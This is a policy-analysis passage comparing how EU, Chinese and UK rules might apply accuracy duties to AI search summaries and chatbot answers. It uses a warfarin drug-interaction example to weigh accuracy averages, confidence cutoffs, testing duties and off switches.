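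An AI Overview about warfarin would normally fall outside these categories, as would a general chatbot's answer, because neither Google nor OpenAI offers the service specifically as a medical device. This leaves a large gap, because the Act's accuracy duty would apply to a regulated medical program but not to a general assistant that gave the same wrong dose. A rule based on what people ask, rather than what the developer intended, would close the gap, but the company would have to recognize dangerous questions as they arrived.

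These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, but amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2026, the Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This helps readers who don't realize they are using AI, but a labeled answer can still be wrong.

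### China's rules for public services and prominent positions

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company or university uses only internally. Providers must take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required the output itself to be true and accurate, but the final version dropped this requirement because no language model could guarantee it.

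Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. Both an AI search summary and a chatbot could meet this condition, because it depends on the service's possible influence and not on whether the reader requested an answer.

A technical document from 2024, which became a national standard the following year, adds numerical thresholds. Testers must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test set, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The system must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing the test by declining to answer almost everything.

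However, the tests behind the 90% figure mainly check for content that the authorities consider unsafe, including political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so the figure is not an accuracy threshold. Serious inaccuracy is a listed risk for services that need greater safety, such as medical information and psychological counseling, so here too the accuracy requirement depends on the stakes.

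Another set of Chinese rules, in force since 2020, comes closer to regulating placement. Online platforms must guard against certain kinds of undesirable content everywhere, and must not display it in prominent positions such as home pages, pop-up windows and lists of popular searches. One kind is an exaggerated headline that seriously misrepresents its article, so a stricter rule applies to such headlines in those positions.

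This is a precedent for a rule based on prominence, but a rather unattractive one for supporters of accuracy. The same rules restrict celebrity gossip and vulgarity, and encourage platforms to fill prominent positions with content that promotes official values. Their aim is more to control what the public notices than to ensure that it is true. China's rules on pop-up notifications, in force since September 2022, forbid distorting the meaning of a news headline, which is what Apple's summaries did to BBC headlines. But Chinese websites that republish news must follow the same rule on an ordinary page, so it doesn't set a higher standard for notifications.

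### Which precedents apply to AI answers

The table shows how each approach might apply to an AI Overview and a chatbot's answer to the same question.

| Approach | What triggers the heavier duty | What it requires | AI Overview compared with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk management and audits | Same tier for Google Search and ChatGPT's search function |
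| EU television rules (2010) | Broadcasting instead of viewing on demand | Mainly protection of children | Might be stricter for the overview |
| *Pacifica* and *Sable* | Indecent content that people don't request | Limits on indecency | Unclear, because the reader typed a search |
| Due accuracy (UK) | Mainly broadcast news; then subject and expectations | Accuracy suited to the circumstances | Depends on what readers expect |
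| FDA guidance (2022) | A single recommendation | Regulation as a device | Might be stricter for the chatbot |
| EU AI Act | High-risk intended use | Appropriate accuracy | Normally neither |
| China's Interim Measures | Service to the public | Measures to improve accuracy | Both |
| China's rules on prominent positions | Prominent display | No misleading headlines or other undesirable content | Might be stricter for the overview |

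Broadcasting laws give the strongest legal support for a placement-based rule. They show that legislators can reasonably give people more protection from content they did not request. But the rules on harmful programs and indecent language protected people from material they did not want to encounter, a problem that choosing the material largely solved. False answers are a different problem, because people can still get them when they choose to ask a question.

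British news regulation avoids this objection because it deals with accuracy. Its history could support a higher standard for AI Overviews, particularly if Google's results page is becoming the common source of facts that the evening news once was. Still, British broadcasters accepted these duties as part of a licensing system that also controlled who could broadcast. Parliament has since moved to extend due accuracy to large on-demand services. A legislator who copied the current approach would more likely apply one flexible standard to large AI services than exempt the ones people choose.

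For accuracy itself, the AI Act and China's technical standard better support a trigger based on stakes. Both set stricter requirements where a mistake could do serious damage, and neither lowers the standard because the user asked for the answer. The AI Act would need a broader trigger to cover general search and chat, since its current categories leave out most of the medical questions people ask there.

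The Digital Services Act is the most useful model for supervision. It makes large companies look for risks and lets outsiders examine the results, and this process can take placement into account. If Google's tests found that people caught fewer mistakes in AI Overviews than in AI Mode, Google would have reason to include the difference in its risk assessment and show fewer doubtful overviews. The Commission could ask for that evidence without first deciding that every default answer must be more accurate than every answer in a chat.

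## Ways to write a placement-based rule, and how each can fail

Google already decides which searches get an AI answer, so any legal rule would check or replace the company's own standard. A rule based only on placement could have odd results, such as removing a doubtful answer from above the search results but leaving the same answer one click away in chat.

### Google's published criteria

Google shows an AI Overview when its systems judge that it would add something to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. In its March 2025 document, Google says it tries not to show overviews for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, or for "data voids", which are unusual searches with little good information on the web. For many questions about health and money, the overview is supposed to tell readers when to consult an expert or check the information.

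AI Mode also generally returns ordinary search results when confidence is low. Google still expects it to answer "far more queries" than AI Overviews, including more complex ones, and attributes this to more advanced models. A better model would pass the same cutoff more often, but a lower cutoff would also produce more answers. Google doesn't disclose the cutoff for either feature, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The document also leaves out how Google measures confidence, what share of answers it withholds, and how often the displayed answers are wrong.

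The published criteria have also changed. After the advice about eating rocks, Google (2024) said that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news. The March 2025 document said only that they "may not appear" for current events, and that AI Mode was more likely to return links for such questions. The version published two months later, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), omits both statements. The deletions don't prove that the practice changed, but in 2026 Common Sense Media got AI answers about news that was only days old.

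### One drug question under five rules

Suppose people who take warfarin ask whether they can also take ibuprofen. Some type the question into an ordinary search and others ask a chatbot. In both places, the system's answer has a 93% chance of being right. The table shows what would happen under five possible rules. The 93% and all the limits in the table are illustrative.

| Rule | What a regulator would measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Above search results | In chat |
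|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum average accuracy: 95% for overviews, 90% for chat | Share of right answers in a random sample from each surface | The company, for testing and better models | Answer appears if the average passes | Answer appears if the average passes |
| Cutoff for each answer: 95% for overviews, 90% for chat | The system's confidence, compared with how often it is right | Searchers who lose right answers | No AI answer | Answer appears |
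| Common floor of 80%, rising to 95% for high-stakes topics | The same, plus whether the system recognizes high-stakes questions | People with medical, legal and financial questions | No AI answer | No AI answer |
| Duties to test, publish and correct, scaled to exposure | Whether the tests are sound and how fast the company fixes mistakes | Companies with large audiences | Answer appears, at least until a test finds a problem | Answer appears, at least until a test finds a problem |
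| Right to turn default answers off | Whether the switch works, lasts and carries no penalty | The company, and readers who have to find the switch | Answer appears unless the reader has turned it off | Answer appears |

### Averages and cutoffs

An average is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, but it would do little for people asking about warfarin. Suppose 2% of searches with an overview are about drugs. If overviews were right 70% of the time on drugs and 97% on everything else, the average would still be about 96.5%, and the company would pass. Common Sense Media argues that for a default answer machine, "average accuracy is the wrong measure", because readers need to know whether they can trust the answer in front of them. It also refuses to average its own ratings, so that good results in one area can't offset life-threatening failures in another. A regulator could set a separate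 average for each topic, but that would require much more testing.

A cutoff for each answer would withhold the doubtful warfarin answer, but it might not help readers on balance. If 1,000 people search, withholding the answer spares about 70 of them a wrong one and deprives about 930 of a right one. If they would all have relied on it, and a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the rule avoids 700 units of harm but gives up 930 units of benefit. Withholding the answer helps on balance only if a wrong one does more than about 13 times as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true if the links below already include a clear hospital page, because a right answer would then add little.

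The 1,000 searchers could also open the chat and get the answer that the rule withheld. A legislator would need evidence that they would read it more carefully there, and the experiments don't provide that evidence.

To enforce a cutoff on AI Overviews, the regulator would need Google's internal records to check whether answers rated, say, 95% likely to be correct were right about 95% of the time.

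### A higher bar for serious questions

The third rule treats the two surfaces alike and requires more certainty about drugs than about films. Someone who thinks placement should still matter could add a margin, such as requiring 95% for drug questions in chat and 97% for the same questions when the answer appears by default. Agnoli and colleagues recommend turning overviews off for health questions that are too complex or risky, which is a rule of this type.

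The main difficulty with this rule is recognizing which questions are serious. "Ibuprofen with warfarin" is obviously medical, but someone might search for warfarin in the morning and for "best thing for a bad back" in the afternoon. AI Overviews would miss the connection because they treat each search separately. A regulator would therefore have to test whether a system detects when a question is dangerous, as well as whether its answers are right.

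Common Sense Media's 95% standard for recognizing a crisis shows how this could work. The organization doesn't ask for 100%, because people miss some cases too. It would tolerate false alarms because, it says, offering a hotline to someone who doesn't need it does no harm. That reasoning only partly applies to drug questions, because refusing to answer a harmless question about vitamins has a downside, though usually a small one.

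Readers with medical, legal and financial questions would lose answers under this rule. Some can phone a pharmacist instead, but others turned to a search engine because they couldn't reach one.

### Duties to test, publish and correct

A law could require companies to measure, publish and reduce their error rates, rather than set a percentage they must meet. In the warfarin example, a company that tested 1,000 answers about drug interactions on each surface would find about 70 mistakes on each. The largest services might test every three months and small ones once a year, which fits the argument that services with larger audiences should spend more on accuracy.

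Common Sense Media's 2026 recommendations to Google are the most detailed proposal of this type. The organization says Google should repeat the tests every three months and publish the results until it has fixed the failures. It also says Google should regularly publish figures for crisis detection, harmful content and citation accuracy, separately for children under 13, teenagers and adults.

The organization also wants protected accounts for independent researchers. Google's systems flagged and removed many of the organization's test accounts, which it had set up to look like real children's accounts. The organization considers Google's ability to detect unsafe activity a good sign, but points out that it also lets Google control who examines its product. Google offers outside evaluators a test environment, but this may behave differently from the public search page.

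A duty to correct mistakes is hard to apply in practice because answers change from one search to the next and users usually have no copy of what they saw. Common Sense Media notes that a family harmed by an answer cannot reproduce it. A company could keep displayed answers for a few months so that someone could investigate a complaint, but it would then store more of what people ask about their health.

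### What the UK requires of Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has come closest to imposing such duties on AI search. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status", which lets the CMA write rules for Google alone. Its first rule, the publisher conduct requirement, dates from June 3, 2026 and mostly took effect on December 3.

The requirement is mainly about websites' control over their own material. Google must let them withhold their pages from its AI features without ranking them lower in ordinary search results for doing so. It must attribute material clearly and accurately. It must also tell websites how many clicks they get from its AI features (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*).

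Only one clause of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* deals with accuracy. It requires Google to publish an explanation of the steps it takes to "ensure and measure the factuality" of its AI search features. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA accepts that these features can't always be completely accurate, but expects Google to explain how it deals with mistakes. Google can leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its business, but it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The clause doesn't set an error rate or require Google to publish one.

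The CMA originally had something stronger in mind. As the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes, its draft notes referred to factuality metrics. Google objected that it already had good reason to be accurate, that the figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals, and that they would be of no use to publishers except "bad actors" trying to game its systems. The CMA dropped the metrics for three reasons:

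- AI answers are probabilistic and can't always be completely accurate.
- Publishing figures for Google alone could put it at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with its competitors' figures.
- The CMA had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

The objection about probability is weak, since an error rate is the normal way to describe a system that is sometimes wrong. The objection about competition is more reasonable, but it supports requiring figures from every large AI service rather than from none. The objection about lack of evidence is partly circular, because comparisons are difficult partly because the figures are missing. The CMA was acting under competition law and asking mainly what publishers needed to know, so a health regulator might have weighed the same objections differently.

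The CMA also declined to require a special complaints process for wrong attributions, because Google's index covers billions of websites. It noted that Google gets useful information from its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that dissatisfied publishers can withdraw the affected pages. Withdrawing pages wouldn't have helped the Munich publishers, because the accusation against them wasn't in any of the sources.

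The factuality clause covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the same rule applies to answers shown by default and answers the reader requested within search. It doesn't cover Google's standalone chatbot, Gemini, although publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini too.

The CMA's other measures don't add a duty of accuracy. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI features. This doesn't ensure accurate answers, because a fairly ranked page can be wrong and a model can introduce errors when summarising a good one. In September the CMA consulted on a third measure, about user choice. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that Chrome users on computers and iPhones would see a screen they couldn't skip, offering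 up to 12 search services, possibly including AI assistants. This would make it easier to leave Google, but it wouldn't let users turn off AI Overviews.

The publisher requirement could make some answers worse. If hospitals and newspapers withdrew their pages, AI Overviews might rely more on forums and weaker sites. This is conjecture, since the controls are new and well-run health charities may prefer to keep their pages in. Google could reduce the risk by withholding an overview when too few good sources remain.

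### A right to turn default answers off

An off switch directly addresses the complaint about choice, and a regulator could check it without judging any answers. The regulator would have to test whether the switch works on every device and stays off after an update.

The switch would do less for accuracy. In Verasight's survey, 22% of people said they would turn AI summaries off for all searches. If 22% of the 1,000 people searching about warfarin did so, the other 780 would still see the answer, and it would be wrong for about 55 of them. People who never change a setting, or don't know that AI wrote the summary, would get no protection. Common Sense Media therefore recommends turning AI search features off by default for minors' accounts and school accounts. Google already sets a protective default for minors by turning on SafeSearch, its filter for explicit content. Common Sense Media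 also wants Google to give parents and school administrators the same controls over AI search features that they already have over Gemini.

The dispute over American schools shows how a company can undermine such a right. In November, Jiang (2026) reported in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* on a switch that lets schools turn off Google's AI. Starting in January, schools that use it will also lose Google Search, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). Tangermann reported that Google described the change as "more choice, not less" and promised that its AI features would guide students through problems instead of giving them quick answers. But neither promise gives schools ordinary search without AI.

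Bonggolto (2026) reported in *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* that Los Angeles got around the problem by using another company's filter to block AI Overviews. Opposition among district leaders and policymakers was still growing at the start of December, according to *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026). A large district can buy and manage a filter, but most parents would find that harder.

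The UK requirement forbids Google from penalizing websites that withhold their pages from AI. A similar clause could protect readers who turn AI answers off, by letting them keep the ordinary search results at the same quality and price.

### Side effects and remedies

If a strict rule covered only search, some readers might move to a less accurate chatbot. Suppose the rule removes an overview that is wrong 7% of the time, and the chatbot is wrong 15% of the time on the same question. The rule would cause more wrong answers than it prevented if more than about 47% of readers moved to the chatbot, assuming the others found the right answer in the links. A shift that large seems unlikely. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose overviews were hidden clicked on more links, and hardly any noticed a change. But people with a worrying medical question may be more persistent than the average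 searcher. The remedy is to apply the higher bar to serious questions in chat too, and to have chatbots search the web before answering such questions.

Companies might also merge or rename their surfaces to escape the stricter rule. Google has often moved the boundary between AI Overviews and AI Mode, which shows that this would be easy, though there is no sign that Google did so to avoid regulation. Lawmakers can guard against this by describing what a service does instead of naming it. In its notes, the CMA expects Google to define its publisher controls in a "product-agnostic" way, so that they cover any service that produces substantial AI output from search content in response to users' queries. A placement-based rule could do the same by applying the default standard to everything an AI displays before the reader asks it for something.

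A company could tune its system to the test, and there is some evidence of narrow fixes in AI search. When Google removed overviews for two searches about liver tests, slightly different wording still produced one. Google's changes in response to some of Common Sense Media's prompts may have been broader, but if inspectors published their prompts, a company could fix only the answers to those. Inspectors should therefore keep their questions secret and replace them regularly. They should also draw the questions from real searches, with personal details removed, and test the live product.

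Any strict cutoff will almost certainly withhold some useful answers, so a company should have to publish how often it withholds answers as well as how often it is wrong. What it shows instead also matters a great deal. When Common Sense Media's testers said that someone had made or shared intimate images of them, AI Overviews often displayed only links, when a victim needed a hotline or a way to report the crime. For common and dangerous questions, a company could show text that experts had checked, such as a short pharmacist's note on warfarin and painkillers. Such text would need regular updates. Both of Google's AI features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023, so Common Sense Media wants verified contact lists that Google updates on a fixed schedule.

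Fixed costs could favor large companies. If a full testing program cost an illustrative $2 million a year, a service with 200 million users would pay one cent per user, while one with 100,000 would pay $20. This might drive small companies out of the market, but that is conjecture, and large companies complain about costs too. Google told the CMA that the proposed reporting duties were disproportionate and could divert money from innovation. Scaling the duties to exposure would help small companies, as would a public test they could use instead of designing their own. But small services should still have to meet the same minimum standard on drug questions, because a wrong answer that leads to internal bleeding is just as dangerous from a little-known chatbot as from Google.
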